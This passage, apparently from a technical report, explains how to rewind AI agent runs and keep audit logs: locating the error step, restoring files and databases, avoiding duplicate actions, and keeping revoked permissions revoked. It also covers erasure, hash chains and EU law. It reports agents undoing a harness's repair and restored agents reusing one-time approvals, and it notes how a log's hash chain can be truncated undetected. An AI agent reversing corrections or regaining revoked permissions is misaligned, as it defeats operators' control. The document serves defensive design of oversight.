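An operator who doesn't suspect a particular step can use binary search. Each test restores the state after the middle step of the remaining range and reruns the task from there. If the agent recommends Supplier A, the restored state was already contaminated, so the error entered at or before that step; if it recommends Supplier B, the error entered later. Seven tests can distinguish 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities and eight can distinguish 256, so 180 steps need eight tests.

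In the purchasing run, the operator would test steps 90, 45, 67, 56, 61, 58, 59 and 60. The operator would find steps 90, 67, 61 and 60 contaminated and the other four clean, so the error entered at step 60.

This works if a rerun always gives the right verdict, but reruns vary. Suppose they fail 90% of the time from a contaminated point and 20% of the time from a clean one, where the agent may misread the quote again. The operator can repeat each test and go with the majority. With five reruns, a clean point looks contaminated if three or more fail, which has probability

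10(0.2)<sup>3</sup>(0.8)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.2)<sup>4</sup>(0.8) + (0.2)<sup>5</sup> = 0.058

One wrong verdict permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The worst case is an error at the end of the run, where all eight tests fall on clean points. The chance of at least one wrong verdict is then 1 − (1 − 0.058)<sup>8</sup>, or 38%.

| Reruns per test | Total reruns | Wrong verdict on a clean point | Wrong verdict on a contaminated point | Searches that go wrong, at most |
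|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20% | 10% | 83% |
| 5 | 40 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 38% |
| 11 | 88 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 9% |

For an error at step 60, where half the tests fall on contaminated points, the search goes wrong 24% of the time with five reruns per test and 5% with eleven. Clean points produce most of the wrong verdicts, so a stricter rule than a simple majority works better. If the operator calls a point contaminated only when at least seven of eleven reruns fail, the worst-case error rate drops from 9% to about 2%.

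Most of the reruns start in the first half of the run and continue to the end, so they use a lot of input. At 500 new tokens per step, 40 reruns use as much input as 35 complete runs, and 88 use as much as 77.

The calculation assumes that the reruns are independent, the two failure rates are the same at every point, and the operator can recognise a wrong result. It also assumes that every point after the error stays contaminated. Suppose the agent had made a different mistake at step 20 and corrected it at step 50, before misreading the quote at step 60. The test at step 45 would find contamination, and the search would identify step 20 as the error. The operator would return to step 19 and lose 40 steps of usable work.

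Many failures can't be traced to a single step. In 30 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the total loss. Their simulated search, which used 276 continuations per run, found the exact step that did the most damage only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. They did better at locating the point after which the agent almost never succeeds, which they found in all 47 runs. An operator can use that point to rule out snapshots that are too late, but not to identify clean ones.

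Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give a method for finding gradual changes, as long as the failure rate never falls from one point to the next. The operator looks for the place where the rate crosses a chosen level, such as 50%. The program keeps a probability for every possible position, tests near the middle of that distribution, and adjusts the probabilities after each result, so one misleading rerun doesn't rule anything out. In simulations, this needed fewer tests than repeating each step of an ordinary search, but they report the advantage only for 1,000 positions or more. For the purchasing run, choosing among 180 steps takes about 7.5 bits of information, and one rerun at the assumed failure rates provides at most 0.4 bits. A search that is almost never wrong therefore needs at least 19 reruns on average, so a better method could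 need far fewer than 88.

The search can also start where errors are most likely. *BISCEPTER* (2026) does this for ordinary software, where half of the bugs came from the latest 0.69% of changes. It needs 26% fewer tests on average. Agents seem to follow the opposite pattern, since the damage in the coding runs tended to come early. The first test in an agent run should therefore probably fall before the midpoint.

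The log can narrow the search much further. If the dollar sign first appears at step 60, the operator needs to test only the states after steps 59 and 60. Rerunning from each state 11 times takes 22 reruns in total, and at the assumed failure rates both majority verdicts will be right about 99% of the time.

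## Files, permissions and outside actions that a rewind can miss

Once the operator has chosen step 59, the harness can rewind the purchasing agent's conversation to that point, but this doesn't undo changes outside the conversation. Suppose the agent entered "A: $9,200" in a price spreadsheet at step 62 and emailed a colleague at step 140, and a manager revoked its permission to email suppliers at step 150. The harness can restore the spreadsheet if it saved an earlier copy. It can't take back the email, and it should leave the permission revoked.

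### When files and conversation disagree

An operator who restores only part of the state leaves the agent with a context that contradicts its files:

| | Only the conversation goes back to step 59 | Only the files go back to step 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Ends before the misreading | Shows all 180 steps, including the spreadsheet entry |
| Spreadsheet | Contains "A: $9,200" | Has no price for A |
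| Likely mistake | The agent trusts a price it doesn't know it entered | The agent assumes A's price is already there |

In the AgentRewind tests, agents that rewound the conversation but not the files did worse than agents that never rewound. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested what happens when the files go back and the conversation doesn't. They gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents in which they had changed some of the facts. As soon as an agent had read a changed fact, they restored the original document. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model then answered correctly:

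| What the harness did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the old text in the context | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Added a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent look at the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrected or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reopen the file. In the GLM 5.2 runs, agents that reopened it answered 17 of 18 questions correctly, compared with 6 of 22 for those that did not.

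The last row is the researchers' own system, Concord, which records the file each tool result came from. When a file changes, Concord corrects the old text in the context if the change is small. Otherwise it removes the text and tells the agent to read the file again. Concord used 5 to 15% fewer tokens than leaving the old text in place. Its perfect scores come from a small test built around the problem it solves. Concord also doesn't revise summaries or plans based on the old text. In the purchasing run, it could correct a quoted spreadsheet entry, but "A preferred on price" would stay in the summary.

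An agent can also reverse a repair that the harness has made. In *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), agents continued from points just after a real agent error, such as a change to the wrong phone line. In one control test, the harness corrected the error before the agents continued, and they undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

### What Claude Code restores

In Claude Code, a user can create either mismatch by choosing to restore only the conversation or only the files. Even choosing both may leave some files unrestored, because Claude Code doesn't track every change. Anthropic gives these limits:

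| What changed the file | Does a rewind restore it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's file-editing tools | Yes |
| A shell command, after the editing tools had already changed the same file | Yes |
| Only shell commands | No |
| A helper agent | Usually only if the main agent had already edited the file |
| The user, or another session running at the same time | Usually not |

Suppose the purchasing agent ran in Claude Code and filled in the spreadsheet with a shell command, never using the editing tools on it. Claude Code would have no earlier copy to restore. If it had tracked no other file changes since the chosen prompt, the menu wouldn't offer to restore files. The user could rewind only the conversation, and the agent would then find the wrong price it had entered still in the spreadsheet. Anthropic recommends using Git or another version-control system to revert changes that Claude Code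 doesn't track.

### Saving files and running programs together

Restoring every file may not be enough if a program is still running. Suppose a price-comparison program has loaded the spreadsheet into memory. If the harness restores the spreadsheet but leaves the program running, the program may write "$9,200" back the next time it saves.

*DeltaBox* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's commands, that saves files and running programs as a pair. It takes a snapshot in four steps:

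1. It waits for the current action to finish, so that no file is half-written.
2. It freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer, and the old versions stay underneath.
3. It makes a copy of the running program and freezes the copy. The two share memory until one of them changes it, so the copy is quick to make and takes up little space.
4. It makes the snapshot available only when both parts are ready.

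To restore the snapshot, DeltaBox switches back to the saved layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy. It sends no commands to the new program until both steps are done. DeltaBox also saves the program to disk, in case the frozen copy is gone or the agent has several programs running. Restoring from disk took 9.29 ms in tests.

A harness that doesn't save running programs has to copy the files back, restart the agent and repeat its past actions. On coding tasks, this took 14.2 seconds on average, compared with 1.86 ms for DeltaBox's fast path. Copying files accounted for only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Repeating past actions may also repeat their outside effects, such as sending an email.

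Two existing sandboxes that save a whole virtual machine are a closer comparison, and they took an average of 425 and 644 ms to restore a state. Saving and restoring state took 39–51% of total run time with those two, and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The agents in these tests were searching through many possible solutions and restored an earlier state about 28 times per run. Half a second makes no practical difference to an operator who rewinds the purchasing agent once.

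DeltaBox restores only files in the folder it manages, and it can't undo changes on other computers.

### Undoing a change in a remote database

Suppose the company keeps supplier prices in a remote database, where Supplier A's row contains last year's price of $10,200. At step 63, the agent changes the price to $9,200. The harness can't take a snapshot of a database it doesn't control, but it can record how to reverse each change.

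*Planarian* describes a system that does this with a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests to the database. The proxy turns the update into three operations:

1. Save a copy of the row as it was: "A, $10,200".
2. Make the agent's change: "A, $9,200".
3. Record which row changed.

The database carries out all three in one transaction, so it can't make the change without saving the old row. The proxy then adds the reverse operation, "set A's price to $10,200", to an undo log.

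Each Planarian snapshot contains the local files and running programs, along with the current position in the list of database requests. If the snapshot from step 59 was taken after request 12 and the price change was request 13, rewinding to that snapshot undoes request 13 and everything after it, starting with the latest, and then restores the local files and programs. The order in which requests are undone matters if the agent changed the same row twice. Suppose request 15 lowered the price again, from $9,200 to $9,000. Undoing request 15 and then request 13 returns the price to $10,200, but the opposite order would leave it at $9,200.

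This method assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If the accounts agent had corrected the row to €9,200 in the meantime, the undo operation could replace the correct price with last year's. Planarian also rejects any request that it can't undo, and its prototype supports only database operations. An email proxy with the same rule would have to reject every request to send a message.

In replays of recorded runs, with a snapshot after every tool call or database request, Planarian added about 1% to the completion time of system-administration tasks and up to 3% to that of software-configuration and database tasks. The slowdown is small partly because Planarian can take snapshots while the agent waits for the model.

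The researchers also let an agent rewind while playing three games. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much as an agent without snapshots in Mario, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Taking snapshots without allowing rewinds also raised the scores, possibly by changing the games' timing, so rewinding accounts for only part of the gain. Games also suit this method well because a character's death immediately shows the agent that something has gone wrong.

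After a rewind, Planarian keeps the model's context and appends a notice describing the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. The purchasing agent would keep what it had learned, but its context would also still contain "$9,200". Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that a notice alone often isn't enough, although they tested only notices that a file had changed. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by rewinding the context too and carrying the lessons over separately.

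### What happens to the email

The email from step 140 stays sent, whichever of these systems the operator uses. A live rerun from step 59 may send the colleague a second one. If the agent now reads the euro sign correctly, the new email will recommend Supplier B. The colleague will then have two conflicting recommendations and no explanation, because the rewound agent has no record of sending the first.

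The operator can prevent this by adding a note to the context at step 59: "An earlier run emailed a colleague to recommend Supplier A, based on a wrong price." The agent can then write a correction, much like the bank's correcting entry.

The harness can also hold emails until someone has checked them. In the purchasing run, the user noticed the mistake 40 steps after the email, so a short delay without a check would not have helped.

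Leaving an agent to find and repair the outside effects of its own mistakes is risky. Dokme and colleagues tested 12 models on errors in simulated customer-service systems and personal apps. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, corrected the error in 21% of runs without help. In 16% of runs, it also finished the task and met the other requirements, such as telling the user, if there was one, about the error. Repair instructions raised these figures to 43% and 27%. Telling most models that an error had occurred, or even where, made almost no difference.

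Of the 129 errors in the test, 57 had a known fix, 15 could not be corrected with the operations available, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the other 57 could be fixed. They also studied 30 runs step by step to find when a fix stopped being possible. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself, so only a check before the action can help with errors like these.

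### Recognising a repeated request

Suppose the agent can also place orders, and at step 145 it ordered a pump from Supplier A through the company's ordering service. A rerun could order a second pump. An *idempotency key* is an identifier that makes a retry harmless after a crash. A service that recognises the key returns the original result instead of placing another order.

After a rewind, though, the model writes a new tool call, possibly in different words. Whether the service recognises the order then depends on how the harness builds the key:

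| Key built from | Retry after a crash | Same order, worded differently | New order from Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool call's identifier | Recognised | Places a second order | Places a second order |
| The full text of the order | Recognised | Places a second order | Places a second order |
| The purchase number | Recognised | Recognised | Wrongly treated as a repeat |
| The purchase number and the supplier | Recognised | Recognised | Places a second order |

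The last method works best here, but the operator still has to cancel the order from Supplier A. If only the purchase number identified the request, the service would return the result of the old order, and the agent might act as if it had ordered from B.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes letting each tool specify which fields go into the key, so the developer can leave out the wording. By default, the tool recognises repeats for only 24 hours, so if the user noticed the wrong currency two days later, the rerun could place the order again.

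In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the harness computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the full content and the time period. Changing a single word or retrying in a later period produces a new key. If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness first checks whether the action has already succeeded, but two retries at almost the same time can still produce a duplicate.

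In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how rewinding an agent affects payments. They gave the agent a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by a model-generated reference number. After each of the ten restores, the agent used a new number and the bank made the payment twice. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. This was a small test with one model, but the cause is general because the duplicate check relied on text that the model generated again each time.

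Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of outside actions and leaving it unchanged when the agent is restored. A separate model would compare each new request with this record. If the request meant the same as an old one, the harness would return the recorded result. If it differed in substance, such as by naming a new recipient, the harness would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch. They haven't built this system, and the comparing model could make mistakes.

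### State that should not go back

Some state records decisions and spending that a rewind doesn't reverse. If the harness restored all of it from the snapshot, the agent would regain permissions and resources it no longer has:

| State | In the snapshot from step 59 | At step 180 | Correct value after the rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to email suppliers | Granted | Revoked | Revoked |
| Model calls used, out of 300 | 59 | 180 | 180 |
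| One-time approval to pay a deposit | Unused | Used | Used |
| A colleague's consent to let the agent read their calendar | Given | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

If the count of model calls went back to 59, the agent could make another 241. The total would then be 421, over the limit of 300.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system for controlling what agents may do that handles several of these cases. When someone starts a new copy of an agent from a snapshot, the copy receives at most the permissions that are both in the snapshot and still in force:

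permissions after restore ⊆ permissions in snapshot ∩ permissions now

For example, suppose the agent could read quotes and email suppliers at step 59, and can now read quotes and place orders. The copy can only read quotes. If it needs to place orders, someone has to grant that permission again.

Agent libOS also drops any permission that has expired or has a limited number of uses, so the copy can't reuse the deposit approval. The copy's budget comes out of what its parent has left, so a restore can't create extra budget. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action took place, the system treats any one-time permission for it as used and doesn't automatically repeat the action.

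In 33 scripted tasks, none of the 119 actions carried out under the full system was unauthorised. When Zhang switched off the rule that limits the permissions of copied agents, one of 120 actions was unauthorised. The tests check that the rules work as designed, but they don't show how often real agents would need them.

A service that accepts approvals should also keep its own record of which ones agents have used. Zheng and colleagues found that a restored agent could reuse a one-time approval if the service checked only that it was genuine. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

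Withdrawn consent requires another check because a snapshot can contain data as well as the permission to read it. Suppose an agent reads a colleague's calendar at step 20, the colleague withdraws consent at step 160, and the harness then rewinds the agent to step 59. Revoking access prevents the agent from reading the calendar again, but the restored context still contains the old entries. The harness therefore has to check the current consent records and remove those entries before sending the context to the model.

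## Removing bad content while keeping an audit trail

Leaving a colleague's calendar entries out of the restored context keeps them from the model, but they remain in the event log, where anyone with access can read them. An investigator wants the log to stay complete, while a person who has asked a company to erase their data wants it removed from the log too.

### Hiding, removing and destroying

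An operator who wants bad content gone may have any of three aims:

- **Hiding** it means that the harness leaves it out of the model's context.
- **Removing it from working stores** means deleting it from everything the agent uses, such as the scratchpad, the memory store, search indexes and the snapshots it can restore. A copy may stay in an archive that only investigators can open.
- **Destroying** it means that nobody can recover it from any copy, including backups.

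Suppose the purchasing run has two problems besides the false price. At step 45, a sales representative at Supplier B mentioned her medical leave in an email, and she now asks the company to erase her personal data. At step 100, a tool returned a settings page containing the password for a supplier's ordering site.

| | False price | Leaked password | Representative's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide from the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
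| Remove from working stores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Destroy every copy | No, because investigators need it to trace the misreading | Yes, after changing the password | Yes, except what the company has a legal reason to keep |

Changing the password comes first, because that makes every copy useless for logging in to the site, including copies the operator can't reach. The harness resends the conversation with every call, so the provider received the password 20 times between step 101 and the compaction at step 120. If the log stores the whole context with each request, it holds 21 copies, counting the original tool result. A harness that stores each message once and refers to it from later requests has only one copy to destroy.

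The company can honor the representative's request by erasing her name, her phone number and the remark about her leave, and still keep Supplier B's quoted price of $9,900.

### How hidden content comes back

Even with a retraction marker in place, hidden content can return to the model by four routes.

The first is log search, since many harnesses give the agent a tool for searching its own history. If the tool searches the raw events, a search for Supplier A's price will return event 238, which the harness has hidden from the context. The tool should instead search the same filtered view that the harness uses to build the context. Only named investigators should have access to the raw events.

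Restoring an old snapshot can also bring the content back. The snapshot from step 80 contains the note "A: $9,200, cheapest" but not the marker that the operator appended after step 180. The harness should keep a current list of retractions and erasures outside the snapshots and apply it after every restore, before the agent runs. Zhang's Agent libOS handles revoked permissions similarly. The list should contain event identifiers instead of the hidden text, or it becomes another copy of that text.

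Summaries are harder to clean up. The summary containing "A preferred on price" is a separate event, so hiding event 238 doesn't change it. The operator has to withdraw the summary and rebuild it, as they would a memory derived from a false one. If the summary is encrypted, the operator should discard it and compact the original messages again without the hidden ones.

A branch that starts before content was hidden can bring that content back. In the L3M system of Eisenach and colleagues, a branch from step 150 doesn't include a marker appended after step 180 to hide a wrong price, so the price would return to the model's context. This is dangerous if the hidden content is a password. The harness should apply the list of erasures to every branch.

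An operator can test all four routes by planting a harmless, unique string, hiding it, and then trying to get it back. If a later context contains the string, a route is still open. The test finds only exact copies, so it would miss a summary that reworded the content.

Shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily delete what it read. When an operator retires an agent in L3M, the system deletes its permissions and a later cleanup deletes its inbox, but the log remains. Similarly, when ChronoMem removes later memory versions, it clears them from the working store but not necessarily from the log.

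### A log that stays verifiable after a deletion

If an operator deletes an event's content, an auditor can use a *hash chain* to check that nobody has changed the rest of the log. The chain uses a hash function H for which nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

For each event e<sub>i</sub>, the harness draws a random number r<sub>i</sub>, for example one of 256 bits, and computes

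c<sub>i</sub> = H(r<sub>i</sub> || e<sub>i</sub>)

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || c<sub>i</sub>)

The sign || joins the two values end to end, and h<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. c<sub>i</sub> depends on one event, while h<sub>i</sub> depends on that event and all earlier ones.

Suppose a short log has three events, and the operator destroys the content and the random number of the second:

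| Event | Content | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the settings page | e<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>1</sub> |
| 2 | The tool returns the page, with the password | c<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> |
| 3 | The agent reports that the order form is ready | e<sub>3</sub>, r<sub>3</sub>, c<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>3</sub> |

An auditor can still check the chain:

1. Compute c<sub>1</sub> from r<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>1</sub>, then h<sub>1</sub> from h<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub>, and compare both with the stored values.
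2. Take the stored c<sub>2</sub>, since its content is gone, and check that H(h<sub>1</sub> || c<sub>2</sub>) equals h<sub>2</sub>.
3. Compute c<sub>3</sub> from r<sub>3</sub> and e<sub>3</sub>, and check that H(h<sub>2</sub> || c<sub>3</sub>) equals h<sub>3</sub>.

If someone had altered event 1, the check in step 2 would fail. The check still works after the deletion because the chain uses c<sub>2</sub> and not the content itself. If the harness had computed h<sub>2</sub> directly from h<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, nothing would connect h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>2</sub> after the deletion, and someone could rewrite event 1 and h<sub>1</sub> unnoticed.

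The random number r<sub>2</sub> prevents anyone from recovering the password by guessing. Without it, c<sub>2</sub> would be H(e<sub>2</sub>), and anyone who knew the layout of the settings page could fill in one password after another until the hash matched. A machine that tries 10 billion passwords per second would get through all of the roughly 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters in 21 seconds. If the hash includes r<sub>2</sub> and the operator then destroys it, the attacker would also have to guess a 256-bit number, which is infeasible. The operator has to destroy r<sub>2</sub> along with e<sub>2</sub>, because anyone who has r<sub>2</sub> can guess the password as easily as if the hash didn't include it.

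Checking the chain doesn't detect whether someone has cut off its end. If an administrator deletes every trace of event 3, the first two events still form a valid chain. The administrator could also replace event 2 and recompute every later hash. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to Agent libOS's database can alter its records. The hash check in ESAA, by dos Santos Filho, has the same weakness, because if someone rewrote both the log and the stored hash, the altered log would pass the check.

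The harness therefore has to send the latest hash and its event number to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. An auditor who holds "3, h<sub>3</sub>" will notice if the log has only two events. The hash doesn't reveal what the events contain. An administrator could still remove events added since the last hash was sent undetected, which could be up to an hour of events if the harness sends one every hour.

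A valid chain also doesn't show that a deletion was justified. An operator who wanted to hide the misreading could destroy the content of event 238 and its random number, and every check would pass. Each deletion should therefore add an event that records who destroyed what, when and why, preferably with a second person's approval.

Old content is harder to delete when a system keeps its log or memory in Git. Git computes each version's identifier from its files and the versions before it, so removing a password from an old version usually means rewriting that version and every later one. This changes their identifiers and breaks any outside record that refers to the old ones.

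### Destroying a key instead of the data

Deleting an event's content removes only one copy at a time. The operator can instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. When the representative asks for erasure, the operator destroys her key. Every encrypted copy of her data becomes unreadable at once, including copies in snapshots, backups and branches that the operator has forgotten about. If the harness computes the hash chain from the encrypted text, destroying the key doesn't change the log, so the chain still verifies.

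Key destruction doesn't affect copies that the harness never encrypted, and it fails if a copy of the key survives:

| What survives | Why | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext snapshots | A snapshot of a running program can include text the harness had decrypted for use | Delete those snapshots or encrypt them under the same key |
| Embeddings | The harness computed them from readable text, and researchers have reconstructed short texts from embeddings | Delete them and rebuild the search index |
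| Key backups | Last night's backup of the key store still contains the key | Treat the erasure as incomplete until the backups expire |
| Provider logs | The model provider received the text in readable form | Ask the provider to delete it, or agree in advance that it won't keep requests |

The harness also has to identify whose data an event contains when it writes the event. If the purchasing agent noted "Supplier B's contact is away until March" without naming the contact, the harness might store that sentence in plain text or encrypt it under another person's key, and destroying the contact's key would not erase it.

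Companies struggle with erasure in ordinary databases too. When the European Data Protection Board reviewed how organisations handle erasure requests, 764 of them answered its questionnaire. Some relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion (EDPB, 2026). Replacing the representative's name with "Person 17" would not anonymise her if the log still gave her employer, her job and the dates of her leave. According to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, organisations also had difficulty choosing retention periods and deleting data from backups.

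### What European law requires

The EU's main privacy law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), gives companies reasons both to delete data and to keep records. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, quoted in IDPC's *Data Protection Principles*, a company may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. It may keep the data longer only for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. But Article 5 also requires the company to show that it complies, which is hard to do without records.

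Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires a company to erase a person's data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws the consent on which its use depended. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions for data that is necessary for freedom of expression, legal obligations, official tasks, public health, archiving, research or legal claims. For example, tax law might oblige the company to keep Supplier B's invoice, but it wouldn't justify keeping the remark about medical leave.

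The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would generally qualify, but one that buys laboratory pumps probably would not.

| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who develop the system | Keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months |
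| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | The same |

None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. An amending act signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the old date of 2 August 2026 for Article 19.

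The rules apply to systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The two laws can conflict when someone asks for erasure within the six months, as a rejected job applicant might after three months. The retention rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data the company needs to meet a legal obligation. Each law's exception can therefore defer to the other law, and neither text fully settles which takes precedence.

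The company can often avoid the conflict by keeping less content. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, and doesn't mention a full transcript. The company might keep the decision, its time and the system version, but erase the applicant's CV. This is harder for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the input data that led to a match.

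People disagree about how much detail an audit trail needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work involving people, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Recording roles, delegation and oversight would help an investigator, but it would also put more information about employees in the log.

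The six months are a minimum, which the German privacy site datenschutz-notizen treats as a baseline for retention schedules. A company that wants to keep personal data longer still needs a reason under the GDPR. The amending act also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain all data the Office needs to assess their compliance. The Office mainly supervises companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Such an order could interrupt a company's normal deletion schedule.

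### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

OpenAI faced this kind of conflict in the United States. The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers later joined. They wanted conversation logs to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, so evidence could disappear during the case.

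On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers, or developers whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out storing their data.

In October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order, along with data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. A conversation that a user deleted in June 2025 might therefore still have been stored after that duty ended.

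The dispute then moved to which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Sizov, 2026). OpenAI had argued that retrieving and anonymising the logs would be a technical burden and raise privacy concerns. It delivered the sample in December 2025, reportedly with so much text blacked out that the court called it unusable.

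On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a Daily News lawyer who accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". The motion's accusations include deleting conversation logs and concealing search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Sizov adds that the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of outputs despite a preservation order and replacing millions of logs in the sample. They also say OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit.

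These are one side's allegations. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

A hash chain with outside copies of its hashes could help settle some of these accusations. It would show whether someone had replaced or removed logs after the harness recorded them, but not what the missing logs contained or whether the company had chosen a fair sample.

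The case also shows why a system should treat the three aims separately. When a user deletes a conversation during such an order, the company can immediately hide it from the model and remove it from working stores. It keeps one encrypted copy in a restricted archive and deletes that copy when the order ends. Destroying the user's key during the order would permanently destroy evidence.

For European users, the GDPR makes such a hold harder to justify. Its exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so an order from a New York court doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims might apply, but only to data necessary for the claim, so preserving a relevant sample is easier to defend than preserving every conversation.

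### How long to keep the log

The main reason to keep full logs is that some mistakes surface late. In the purchasing run, nobody looked for the misreading until 120 steps after it happened. Full logs also help to hold companies to account. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office can fine a company up to five years after an infringement, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A company that deletes its logs then may have nothing left to show that it acted properly.

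Supporters of short retention reply that most runs never need an investigation, so a company could keep the full text only for runs that failed or led to a complaint. But the purchasing run looked successful until a user noticed the euro sign. If the user had noticed it after the deletion date, the company would have had only the wrong recommendation and no way to explain it.

Privacy is the best reason to delete early, because deleted data can't reach a court, a thief or the company's next owner. The sales representative wrote to arrange a sale, not to have her medical leave stored in a searchable archive. Encryption and access rules reduce the risk, but a company can change its rules, and a court can order it to disclose what it has. The ChatGPT users whose conversations ended up in the sample had no say in it.

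The same fact makes early deletion attractive to a company with something to hide. Publishing a fixed deletion schedule in advance makes selective deletion easier to spot, as long as the company suspends scheduled deletions when it learns of a dispute.

Theft is also a concern, because an agent's log gathers passwords, quotes and private emails in one place. Encrypting the log protects it only if the thief doesn't also get the keys, and a running harness needs access to those keys. The company can reduce this risk by moving old logs to an archive whose keys the harness can't use.

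Storage cost is a weaker argument for deleting logs. A company with 10,000 runs a day, at 360 KB each like the purchasing run, would collect about 1.3 terabytes in a year and pay about $26 a month to store it at 2 cents per gigabyte. If it stored the whole context again at every step, a year's logs would take up 119 terabytes and cost about $2,400 a month. Most of the difference comes from storing each message once, which doesn't require deleting anything. The larger expense is probably the staff time needed to search old logs in response to erasure requests and lawsuits.

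A company can also keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. It could destroy the text after a few months and keep the hashes, event types and times for years, if these don't identify anyone. The remaining log would prove that the model responded at 10:42:07 and that a tool then compared two prices. It wouldn't include the dollar sign, so nobody could use it to explain the mistake.

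A company should therefore keep the text for about as long as mistakes usually take to surface. It can estimate this by recording the delay each time someone finds a mistake, then choosing a period that covers, say, 95% of cases. But if it already deletes the text after 90 days, it can't trace mistakes that surface later, so they may never enter the record and 90 days will look sufficient. To get a fair estimate, it has to keep a sample of runs for much longer, with personal data removed where possible.
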